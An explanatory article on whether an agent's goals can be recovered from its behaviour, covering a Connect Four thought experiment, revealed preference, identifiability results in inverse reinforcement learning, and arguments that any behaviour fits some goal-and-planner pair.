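# Can an agent's goals be recovered from its behaviour?

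## What does it mean to recover a goal from behaviour?

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program. People infer goals constantly, mostly without noticing, and several research fields study goal inference as a formal problem. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys this work in artificial intelligence. It defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its current goal. Dialogue systems use such models to work out what a user wants, and self-driving cars use them to anticipate what other cars will do. Predicted goals are harder to check than predicted actions because only the actions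 can be observed.

### The Connect Four question

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping coloured discs into the columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four of their own colour in any direction wins. Suppose a spectator watches perfect players for enough games to know what they choose in every position, but is never told what counts as winning. Could the spectator deduce that the aim is four in a row? A participant asked this in July 2011, in an online discussion that grew out of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a machine that shoots at blue things although nothing in its program looks like a goal. The participant did not know the answer but thought it mattered a good deal. If goals can't be recovered even in a game whose players certainly have them, there is little hope of testing people or programs for hidden goals.

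A record of a player's moves in every position would be large, but one could now be produced for Connect Four. The game has about 4.53 trillion positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). James Allen and Victor Allis solved it independently in 1988, and Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed an 89.6-gigabyte table that lists every position as won, drawn or lost. One could remove those labels and show a spectator only the moves that follow from them.

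The 2011 discussion produced two proposals. One was to go through all possible goals from the simplest upwards, work out how perfect players would pursue each, and keep the first that reproduces the record. This would be far too slow for anything complicated, but it is possible in principle for a small game. The other was to look at what the final positions have in common. Every game that stops before the board is full ends with four in a row, and no earlier position contains such a line, so four in a row must end the game. This method works even if the players are bad, as long as they don't resign, but it doesn't show whether the player who completes the line has won or lost. Another participant pointed out that a game of Jenga ends when the tower falls, which is what the players are trying to avoid.

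The moves before the end of a Connect Four game can show a spectator whether four in a row wins or loses, provided the spectator knows that the players are good at getting what they want. Players often threaten to complete a line on the next turn, and when the opponent can still save the game by filling the gap, a perfect player does so. If completing a line lost the game, that player would have good reason to leave the gap open, since the other side might have to fill it and lose. A spectator who doesn't know whether the players are competent can't tell which goal they have, because perfect players of Connect Four make exactly the same moves as perfectly incompetent players of the reversed game. The same is provably true of any goal and its opposite.

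Calling play "perfect" already assumes something about the goal. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) defines perfect play by win, draw or loss alone, with no preference for quick wins. The reference program in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* also counts the moves to the end, so it distinguishes fast wins from slow ones. A player that is perfect by outcome alone may take longer than necessary to win. In a lost position, all its moves are equally good by that standard, so an observer can learn nothing about its goal from the move it chooses.

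### The objection that goals must come first

The puzzle matters because many ordinary judgements depend on goals. For example, one runner overtakes another. If both want to finish first, they are competitors and the runner in front has an advantage. But if the runner in front is a pacemaker, paid to help the other set a record, they are partners and being ahead is not a success. Their positions on the track are the same in both cases. "Competitor", "advantage" and "success" seem to have no meaning until someone specifies each party's goals, and if we cannot recover those goals from behaviour, such judgements appear to have no basis.

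Formal definitions have the same structure. In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) assumes nothing about what goes on inside an agent and relates only its behaviour to the goal it can be seen as "trying" to reach. He still has to name a goal before he can grade the behaviour, because he scores each choice from 0 to 1 relative to a given utility function. A choice that scores high under one function can score low under another.

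But Wolpert's score also shows where the objection may go too far. Two utility functions that rank the available outcomes in the same order always give the same score, whatever numbers they assign. To tell who is winning at Connect Four, we need to know that a line wins, but not how much the players care or whether they like to win quickly. The objection applies only when a judgement depends on some part of the goal that behaviour doesn't determine, so we need to say exactly what a goal is and which parts of it are in question.

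### Terms

Most of the research uses a small shared vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whatever chooses the actions | A commuter |
| Environment | The situations that can arise, the actions open in each, and the chances of what follows | The streets, the buses and their delays |
| Policy | A rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation | Take the bus in the rain, otherwise walk |
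| Reward function | Numbers that say how much the agent values each state, action or step | Minus 1 for each minute in the rain |
| Utility | A number for how much the agent values a whole outcome or course of events | Minus 12 for a trip with twelve wet minutes |
| Planner | Whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's mistakes and biases | A habit of underestimating the wait for the bus |
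| Noisy rationality | Choosing better actions more often, though not always | Taking the better route on most days |
| Payoff | What a player in a game gets from a combination of everyone's actions, measured by its own goal | In rock-paper-scissors, 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, minus 1 for a loss |
| Best response | The action or policy that serves a player's goal best, given what the others do | Paper, against someone who always plays rock |
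| Nash equilibrium | A combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others | Both players show each sign a third of the time, at random |

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) attaches a reward R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) to each step. The agent cares about the sum of the rewards along its path, where each reward is multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of that sum.

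A noisily rational agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the rationality parameter. If one of two routes is better by one unit, a commuter with β = 1 takes it about 73 per cent of the time, with β = 3 about 95 per cent, and with β = 0 half the time. This model of error is convenient, and it also lets an observer who knows β work out from the frequency of mistakes how much better the better route is, which a flawless commuter's choices would not reveal.

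### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "inferring a goal" for at least three jobs of very different difficulty.

The easiest version of the task is to pick a goal from a known list. Suppose a spectator at Connect Four knows that a line of four either wins or loses, but not which, and that the players are competent. Seeing a player fill a gap in one well-chosen position is then enough to tell. Much of what Albrecht and Stone call plan recognition is of this kind. The observer starts with descriptions of possible plans and works out which of them fits the actions so far. This is not always easy in practice, because the number of plans that fit can grow exponentially when goals break down into many sub-steps.

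Estimating a reward function is a different task, which Albrecht and Stone treat separately as utility reconstruction. The observer has to estimate a number for every state or step, without a list of named goals to choose from. For Connect Four, a full table of rewards for positions would have about 4.53 trillion entries. A good estimate might predict play very well and still contain nothing that a person would recognise as "get four in a row", so somebody would have to find that pattern in the numbers afterwards.

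The third job is to find a goal without being given a list, and to express it in a form people can read. Kaiser (2012), in *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity*, came close to doing this for Connect Four, with a method much like the first proposal from 2011. His program watched videos of people playing and sorted the final positions into winning and not winning. It then searched for a logical formula that was true of all the winning positions and none of the others, trying formulas with few variables and little nesting first. In effect, the formula it found for Connect Four is true when some disc is linked to another by exactly three steps in one direction, with every disc along the way the same colour. The learning took 98 seconds on a laptop.

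There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The first is that Kaiser told the program who had won. It had four videos of wins by the first player, four of wins by the second, thirteen of games that nobody won and four of illegal moves. *Inductive general game playing* (2019), in which a program has to learn the rules of 50 games from records of play, also includes the players' scores in its examples. In both cases the learner is given what the spectator of 2011 had to work out. The second is that Kaiser's program already had the concepts of row, column, diagonal and colour. How simple a formula is depends on the vocabulary it's written in, and without the concept of a diagonal the winning condition would have been much more complicated. A vocabulary is in effect a loose list, so it's doubtful whether anyone ever does the third job entirely from scratch.

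### How much counts as recovery

People who disagree about whether behaviour reveals goals often have different standards in mind. There are four in common use.

In the strictest sense, recovering a goal means recovering the exact reward function, with every number right. Optimal behaviour alone can never determine those numbers, because a player who values a win at 1 makes the same moves as one who values it at 100.

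A more reasonable aim is to recover the reward function up to changes that never affect the agent's choices. One such change is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. Another is potential shaping, which assigns every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, each step adds what the next one subtracts, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. The total reward of every path from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the agent has no reason to act differently. For most purposes, two reward functions that differ only in these ways express the same goal.

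When even that isn't possible, the observer can report the feasible set, meaning all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour under stated assumptions. The observer can always meet this standard, but the set may be enormous. It can still be useful, because some conclusions hold for every function in the set.

The most lenient standard drops the reward function and requires the observer only to predict what the agent will do in new situations, but it can be the hardest of the four to meet. Suppose a risky action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chances, and a safe action is worth 4. One agent values A at 10 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 10. Both expect 5 from the risky action, so both always take it, and an observer can't tell them apart. If the chance of A then rises to nine in ten, the first agent expects 9 from the risky action and keeps taking it,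 while the second expects 1 and switches to the safe action. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply practically anything about the new behaviour. Their result relies on rewards that depend on where a step leads, and it fails for simpler reward functions that ignore this.

The same paper gives a way to decide which standard an observer needs. Let *f*(R) be what the observer would see if R were the true reward function, and *g*(R) what the observer wants to know. The data are good enough if any two reward functions with the same *f* also have the same *g*. For example, an observer who wants to copy an optimal agent in the environment where they watched it needs only a reward function with the same optimal policies, so the remaining uncertainty about R does no harm.

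### What the observer gets to see

In that test, *f* matters as much as *g*, and "behaviour" can mean several things. Often the observer has only actions, and not all of them. In the 2011 question, the observer has a complete policy, with a choice for every position. Games between perfect players would show far less, because such players never reach most of the 4.53 trillion positions. Many goals that differ only in those unreached positions could produce the same games. Sometimes the observer is also unsure what the actions were. Albrecht and Stone give the example of simulated robot football, where a player must infer what the others did from changes on the field.

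An observer can learn more by watching an agent act in several environments. The difference between the two agents above would have been obvious if the observer had watched them under both sets of odds. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data always narrows the possibilities when each source rules out some that the other leaves open. They add that most kinds of data from one fixed environment leave much the same possibilities open, which is a reason to vary the environment before collecting more data from the same one.

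Outcomes also help, because an observer who sees the total score of every possible course of events can work out everything about the reward function except how the total divides among the steps and what the agent would get for steps that can't happen. Statements help too, including answers about which of two courses of action is better. Skalse and colleagues show that someone who makes mistakes in these answers can be more informative than someone who never does. Faultless answers reveal only how the options rank. If a person errs more often when two options are close in value, the error rate also shows how far apart they are, although this takes unlimited data and errors of exactly the assumed form. *A Robot that Learns Connect Four Using Game Theory and Demonstrations* (2020) describes a more practical use of statements. The robot learned the winning conditions of Connect Four and its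 variants from a single demonstration and a few trial examples, because it could ask a person questions about what it had seen.

All of the results from Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer correctly models how the agent turns its goal into actions. They say this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, and that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisily rational in the way the formula requires.

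## How much does the behaviour of a rational agent acting alone reveal?

An agent's goal is easiest to infer when the agent has a single, unchanging goal, pursues it competently and has no other agents to respond to, and when the observer knows the agent's options and what each leads to. Inference is harder when the agent's competence is unknown or when agents react to one another, but even in the simplest case behaviour leaves much about the goal uncertain.

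### What purchases reveal

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy. This approach is called revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they like the chosen basket at least as much. The observer needs to know prices and the shopper's budget to work out what the shopper turned down. If you see only an orange in someone's bag, you can't tell whether they passed over an apple, a cake or a bus ticket.

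Sometimes a buyer's purchases fit no goal. Suppose tea costs 2 coins a packet and coffee costs 1, and a buyer takes two packets of tea and no coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and the same buyer takes two packets of coffee and no tea. The buyer spends 4 coins each time, although the other basket would have cost only 2. So the buyer chose the tea basket when the coffee basket was affordable, then chose the coffee basket when the tea basket was affordable.

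If the buyer would rather have more than less, liking the two baskets equally can't explain these choices. In the first week, 4 coins would also have bought (1, 2), which is the coffee basket plus a packet of tea. The buyer chose the tea basket, (2, 0), so they must have liked it at least as much as (1, 2), and therefore strictly more than the coffee basket. The same reasoning applied to the second week makes the coffee basket strictly better than the tea basket, and no fixed ranking can place each basket above the other.

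This buyer's choices could still make sense if they were buying presents and wanted whatever was most expensive that week, or if they had stopped liking tea. The test assumes that the goal concerns the goods and not their prices, that it stays the same, and that more is better. When purchases fail the test, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

With more purchases, a contradiction can involve a longer loop of choices, no two of which clash directly. For example, a buyer might choose basket 1 over basket 2, basket 2 over basket 3, and basket 3 over basket 1. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases fits a buyer who maximises some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no loop in which at least one preference is strict (as stated in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference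 cycles*).

Different preferences can lead to the same choices. Suppose the buyer had instead taken (0, 4) when tea was expensive and (4, 0) when coffee was expensive. Each basket would have cost 8 coins in the other week, so the choices don't conflict. A buyer who values tea and coffee equally could make them, and so could one who values a packet of tea at one and a half packets of coffee, or a packet of coffee at one and a half packets of tea. The choices fit any fixed value for a packet of tea between half a packet and two packets of coffee. But if the two prices were equal next week, a buyer who values tea more would buy only tea, and one who values coffee more would buy only coffee.

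Some purchase records pass the test whatever the buyer chooses. If prices stay the same while the budget grows, and the buyer always spends all of it, each basket costs more than any earlier budget. The choices therefore can't form a loop, so passing the test is no evidence that the buyer has a stable goal.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

A shopper gets the goods at once, but in a sequential problem an action can also bring rewards later, so the observer has to work out whether the agent took a step for its immediate reward or for what it led to. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in such problems is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

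In the basic form of their result, reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy, and let Pₐ be the same table for an agent that takes action *a* everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix, γ is the discount factor, and the inequality must hold for every state. The formula is easiest to read from the right. (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward that an agent starting there can expect if it sticks to its policy. Multiplying by P gives the expected value of wherever the policy leads next, and multiplying by Pₐ gives the same for action *a*. So the condition is that the agent could never do better by swapping its usual action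 for another one, just once. The reward for the current state drops out, since the agent collects it whatever it does.

Take a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. In A and B the agent can stay or move on to the next room, and once in C it remains there. At every moment it collects the reward of the room it is in, and the discount factor is 0.9. The observer sees that it always heads straight for C. Ng and Russell's condition then comes down to two requirements:

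- C's reward is at least as large as B's.
- A's reward is no larger than 0.1 times B's reward plus 0.9 times C's.

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for A, B and C meet both requirements. So do rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1, which describe an agent that prefers A to B and accepts B only to reach C. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also meet them. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to what happens, so zero reward everywhere satisfies the condition for any policy in any environment, because the left-hand side is then zero.

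We can rule out zero reward if we assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. As Skalse and colleagues point out, an action the agent never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take. An indifferent agent would sometimes stay in A, and this one never does. But the assumption is strong, since plenty of people with two equally good routes to work always take the same one.

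Another response is to pick one reward function from the feasible set by some rule. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard rule, which comes from Ng and Russell. It chooses the rewards that maximise the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty for large rewards. The analyst chooses the penalty's weight. In the corridor, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, a weight of 1.5 gives 0, 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 gives −1, −1 and 1, which makes A and B places to escape from. A weight of 2 gives zero everywhere. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the analyst's choice of weight.

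### Why means and ends look alike

Rewards can also depend on steps from one state to another, which creates a further ambiguity. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to each step's reward, never changes which policies are optimal. An observer may therefore be unable to tell what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else.

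In a variant of the corridor, the agent can also walk back from B to A, and the walk ends when it reaches C. One agent, the C-seeker, gets a reward of 10 for reaching C and nothing for any other step. Shaping this reward function with a potential of 10 at B and 0 at A and C gives the reward function of a different agent, the B-seeker.

| Step | Reward for the C-seeker | Reward for the B-seeker |
|---|---|---|
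| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to C | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The B-seeker gets 9 for reaching B and nothing for reaching C, yet both agents walk straight from A to C. The C-seeker passes through B because it is on the way. The B-seeker goes to B for the reward and continues to C only because it loses 1 each time it stays in B. At B, the C-seeker values going on at 10, waiting at 9 and turning back at 8.1. The B-seeker values the same three actions at 0, −1 and −1.9. The differences between these values are the same for both agents, so even noisily rational versions of them would behave the same.

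Without its odd penalties for waiting and turning back, the B-seeker would never go to C, because it could keep walking back to A and collecting another 9 for returning to B. Ng, Harada and Russell showed more generally that, unless we know something more about the environment, any change to the rewards other than shaping and rescaling may alter the best policy. An observer might still favour the C-seeker because its description is shorter, but the walk itself provides no evidence for that choice.

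The two agents can be told apart if the walk ends at B. The C-seeker then gets nothing whether it goes to B or stays in A, while the B-seeker still gets 9 for going. If the step carries a small penalty, the C-seeker stays in A and the B-seeker goes to B. The equivalence no longer holds because shaping requires a potential of zero wherever the walk ends, and B's potential was 10.

Blocking the door from B to C would not be enough. If the walk continues, a B-seeker stuck in B loses 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, these losses add up to exactly the 9 it gained by going there, so it is as indifferent as the C-seeker.

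### What mistakes add

A perfect walker's behaviour also doesn't reveal some differences in reward that have nothing to do with shaping. If the C-seeker gets an extra reward of 1 each time it enters B, it still walks straight to C, so someone who watches only perfect walks can't detect the bonus. But the bonus raises the difference in value between leaving A and waiting there from 0.9 to 1. A noisily rational agent with a rationality parameter β of 1 would leave A about 71 per cent of the time without the bonus and about 73 per cent of the time with it.

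An observer can work backwards from such frequencies. For any two actions of a noisily rational agent,

ln(frequency of action 1 ÷ frequency of action 2) = β × (value of action 1 − value of action 2)

If the agent takes one action 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent, the log-odds, which equal β times the gap in value between the actions, are about 1. The gap could be 1 with β equal to 1, or 10 with β equal to 0.1. A careless agent with a strong preference can therefore choose each action as often as a careful agent with a weak one. To work out the size of the gap, an observer needs separate information about how reliable the agent is.

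Observed frequencies are also only estimates. If the 73 per cent comes from 100 choices, the true figure could easily lie between 64 and 82 per cent, and the product between about 0.6 and 1.5. The product is even harder to estimate when one action is much better than the other. If it is 10, the agent picks the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, so an observer who watches a thousand choices will probably see no mistakes and can conclude only that the gap is large.

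In a one-off choice, a gap in value is simply a gap in reward. In a sequential problem, value also includes everything the agent expects to gain later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open when reward depends on the state and the action. Their agent is noisily rational in a slightly different way, because it also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied and takes that bonus into account when it plans. The observer knows its policy π, its discount factor and β. For any numbers *v*(*s*) that the observer cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and gives the states those values:

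R(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state)

So one number per state remains free, as counting confirms. A ten-by-ten grid with five actions in each square has 500 unknown rewards. The policy has only 400 independent probabilities, since the five in each square must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers unknown, one per square.

Cao and colleagues argue that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning deal with this by tacitly treating the agent as short-sighted. In effect, these methods set all the free numbers equal, which amounts to assuming that the agent takes every action for its immediate reward. If somebody walks through B to get to C, the inferred reward would be for going through the doors themselves.

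### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh consider an optimal agent whose rewards depend on states, and divide the observer's uncertainty about those rewards into two parts. The first concerns only the units and zero point of the rewards, which never affect the agent's choices. The second exists because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh show how to remove this second part, provided the observer can decide where every action leads.

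Their procedure starts by finding the agent's favourite state. The observer sorts the states into pairs and sees which state in each pair the agent prefers by letting it stay where it is or swap to the other. All the pairs fit into one environment, and each round halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in each remaining state, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best one. The observer raises α if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays. The value of α at which the agent switches between gambling and staying shows where that state lies between the worst and the best.

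The number of environments this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error allowed. For 100 states and an accuracy of one per cent, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to adjust α. The procedure has one flaw that no amount of observation can fix. If an agent that doesn't care about anything happens to act as if it did, the observer will credit it with a goal.

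Amin and Singh acknowledge that few observers can rearrange the world this freely. They also studied an observer who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five squares were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many pairings of a single maze with a selection rule, and even the best pairing was off by more than 5 on the reward of at least one square.

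Amin and Singh give an example of why one maze is so uninformative. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square *x* may want only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* that it passes on the way. A second maze can show that *y* attracts it too. A third shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8, an observer can infer that *y* is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what *x* is worth. To reduce the number of experiments, they choose each new maze so that even the least helpful response rules out as many reward functions as possible. They prove that this simple rule needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

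Two environments can be enough to recover a noisily rational agent's reward function up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues still assume that reward depends on the state and the action, and that the observer knows β. Behaviour in each environment leaves one unknown number per state. The reward function is the same in both environments, so each state-action pair gives an equation linking the two sets of unknowns. If the environments differ in the right way, these equations determine the reward function up to that constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain the exception, which occurs when one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the rewards in exactly the same way.

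The environments may differ in where actions lead, or only in the discount factor. Suppose the C-seeker and the B-seeker become less patient, and their discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. At B, the C-seeker now values going on at 10 and waiting at 5. The B-seeker still values going on at 0 and waiting at −1. If β is 1, the C-seeker goes on about 148 times for every time it waits, while the B-seeker goes on fewer than three times. Perfectly rational versions of the two would both still walk straight to C, so the change would reveal nothing about them.

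An observer usually can't adjust an agent's patience, but a known risk that the walk will end at any moment affects the agent's planning in the same way as a lower discount factor. The observer could also compare two agents. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two policies as those of two experts with the same reward function, but this requires assuming that the experts want the same thing. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the rewards.

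Observing an agent as a deadline approaches can substitute for observing it in a second environment. At the last step the agent has no future to plan for, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards and any final prize. One step earlier they depend on two steps' worth of rewards, and so on. Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the final prize and the rewards don't change over time, the changes in the agent's policy as the deadline approaches can determine the rewards up to a constant. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its possible paths must be varied enough. In one of their examples, seven steps are enough for an agent that can move from A to B or C, from B to A, and from C to B.

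### What the reward depends on

These results seem to disagree about how much an observer can learn, largely because they make different assumptions about what reward depends on.

If reward depends only on the state, one noisily rational policy in one environment may be enough to recover it. In the first corridor, the agent collects a reward for being in a room. In A it chooses between staying and moving to B, and in B it chooses between staying and moving to C. We can compare the values of all three rooms from how often it makes each choice, and then work out the rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this works when such choices connect all the states and the agent has enough different actions.

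An agent's goals can't be fully recovered from its behaviour if the agent is a piece on a chequered board that must move one square up, down or sideways on every turn. The piece always alternates between black and white squares, so it never gets to choose between the two colours. Adding a bonus to every black square and a matching fine, adjusted for discounting, to every white square wouldn't change its moves, because each bonus or fine would cancel the next.

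If reward depends on the action as well as the state, one policy leaves one number undetermined for each state. If reward also depends on where the action leads, the observer can't tell how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes, as with the two agents who both expected 5 from the same risky action. To work that out, the observer needs to see the action under at least as many different sets of odds as it has outcomes.

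A second environment can help separate an agent's reward from shaping if reward depends only on the state and action. In that case, shaping adds to an action's reward an average over the states the action may lead to. If the transition probabilities change, that average no longer cancels out, so the agent's behaviour can reveal it. This is why Cao and colleagues need only two environments. If reward also depends on the next state, shaping cancels out whatever the probabilities are, so observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity as long as the discount factor and terminal states stay the same.

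This ambiguity doesn't always matter. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier research aimed to imitate an agent in the environments where the observer had watched it. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity does no harm in that setting, provided the observer knows the full policy and the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Even if the observer sees only the agent's journeys, it can infer something about the places the agent never visits. Their rewards can vary a great deal, but they can't be so high that the agent should have gone there.

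Shaping doesn't affect prediction either, so long as the agent's patience and the end points don't change. But it does matter when we judge whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose an accident ends the walk just as the agent reaches B. A B-seeker would already have everything it wanted, while a C-seeker would have nothing. An observer who has seen only completed walks to C, however many, can't tell whether the agent succeeded or failed.

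## What if we do not know how rational the agent is, or whether it has a goal at all?

Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that an agent has a goal and pursues it either perfectly or with errors of a known form. Often an observer doesn't know whether the agent has a goal or how it would pursue one. People have blind spots and bad habits that no formula describes, and some things that look purposeful may have no goal.

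### Every behaviour fits some goal

Finding a goal that fits an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent has one, because such a goal always exists. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows how to construct one in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). His utility function assigns one unit of utility to whatever action the agent would take, given everything that has happened so far, and zero to every other action. The agent earns a unit at every step and any other policy would earn less, so the agent maximises this function.

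By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of twitching, though it's hard to see what it could want. The same is true of Shah's other examples: an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A, and one that follows a randomly generated table of actions.

This is consistent with the finding that some purchases fit no goal. The buyer who took tea when tea was expensive and coffee when coffee was expensive failed the economists' test only because the test limits goals to the goods themselves. A goal that can also refer to prices, dates or the buyer's own actions fits those purchases easily.

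Shah makes a similar point about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles obey a few consistency rules acts as if they were maximising expected utility. These rules exclude very little if the outcomes are whole histories of the world and the observer knows exactly what each action leads to. The observer can then explain any choice by supposing that the agent ranks the history it chose highest. The rules exclude more if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, but we have no general reason to think that an agent's goals are of that kind. So we have to limit what goals can be about, or how complicated they can be, before behaviour can count for or against a goal.

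### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Most people have goals but often pursue them badly. Suppose Ben sets his alarm for six every evening, switches it off when it rings and sleeps until seven. Most of us would conclude that he wants to get up at six but lacks willpower in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat such an explanation as a reward function combined with a planner, which here includes Ben's lack of willpower. A planner *p* produces a policy *p*(R) from a reward function R, and the pair explains an observed policy π when *p*(R) = π.

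Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that any reward function can still explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, using a planner that returns π for every reward function. With such a planner, Ben would treat his alarm clock the same way whether he wanted to get up at six or flood the house. His behaviour hardly limits the planner either, since it rules out only planners that would not produce it under any reward function.

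Nobody would take such a planner seriously, but there are many other ways to explain Ben's behaviour.

| What Ben wants | How his planner works |
|---|---|
| To get up at six | It serves his goal in the evening and fails in the morning |
| Nothing | Indifferent: it returns the same policy whatever the reward |
| To set the alarm and to switch it off, each for its own sake | Greedy: it takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
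| Not to set the alarm and not to switch it off | Anti-greedy: it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Not to get up at six | It works against his goal in the evening and serves it by mistake in the morning |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. An observer can construct all three directly from the policy. The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and the anti-greedy one reverses both the planner and the reward.

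The explanation in which Ben doesn't want to get up at six reverses both the goal and the planner in the usual explanation. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that (−*p*)(R) = *p*(−R). Then (−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R), so reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged. This is why a perfect Connect Four player makes the same moves as a player who always chooses the worst move in a version where winning and losing are swapped.

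Amin and Singh could learn more about an optimal agent by watching it in more environments, but this doesn't help when the planner is unknown. If Ben behaves differently on holiday, each explanation can account for his holiday behaviour too.

### What the uncertainty costs

This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to help Ben get what he wants. A helper's regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted reward signals. It shows that any policy a helper follows will, under some reward function, have at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

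For example, suppose a helper must either wake Ben at six or let him sleep, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to him. The largest possible regret is 2, when the helper chooses an option worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A helper who always wakes Ben risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other strategy does better. So a helper who knows all of Ben's behaviour but nothing about his planner has no better protection against the worst case than a coin toss. The theorem doesn't show that a helper will usually do this badly, because the worst case may involve reward functions that nobody has.

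In physics, it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if their predictions are identical, but with preferences it can. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell this theory from Einstein's, and either would serve us equally well. For preferences, a reader's comment on the post gives the example of someone who would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, and who has never tried heroin but would want more after trying it. Two machines could both predict this person's current behaviour perfectly, yet one that treats the coffee as a mistake would help the person cut down, while one that treats avoiding heroin as a mistake would supply heroin.

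Armstrong and Mindermann find the same ambiguity in manipulation. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The buyer may be rational, and the advertisement changed their goals. Or their goals may have stayed the same, and the advertisement made them act against those goals. Both explanations fit everything the buyer does, whether or not they see the advertisement.

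### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, fails to pick out an agent's goal. The rule is the obvious remedy because we already rely on it in similar cases, such as trusting a straight line through a set of points even though infinitely many other curves pass through them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

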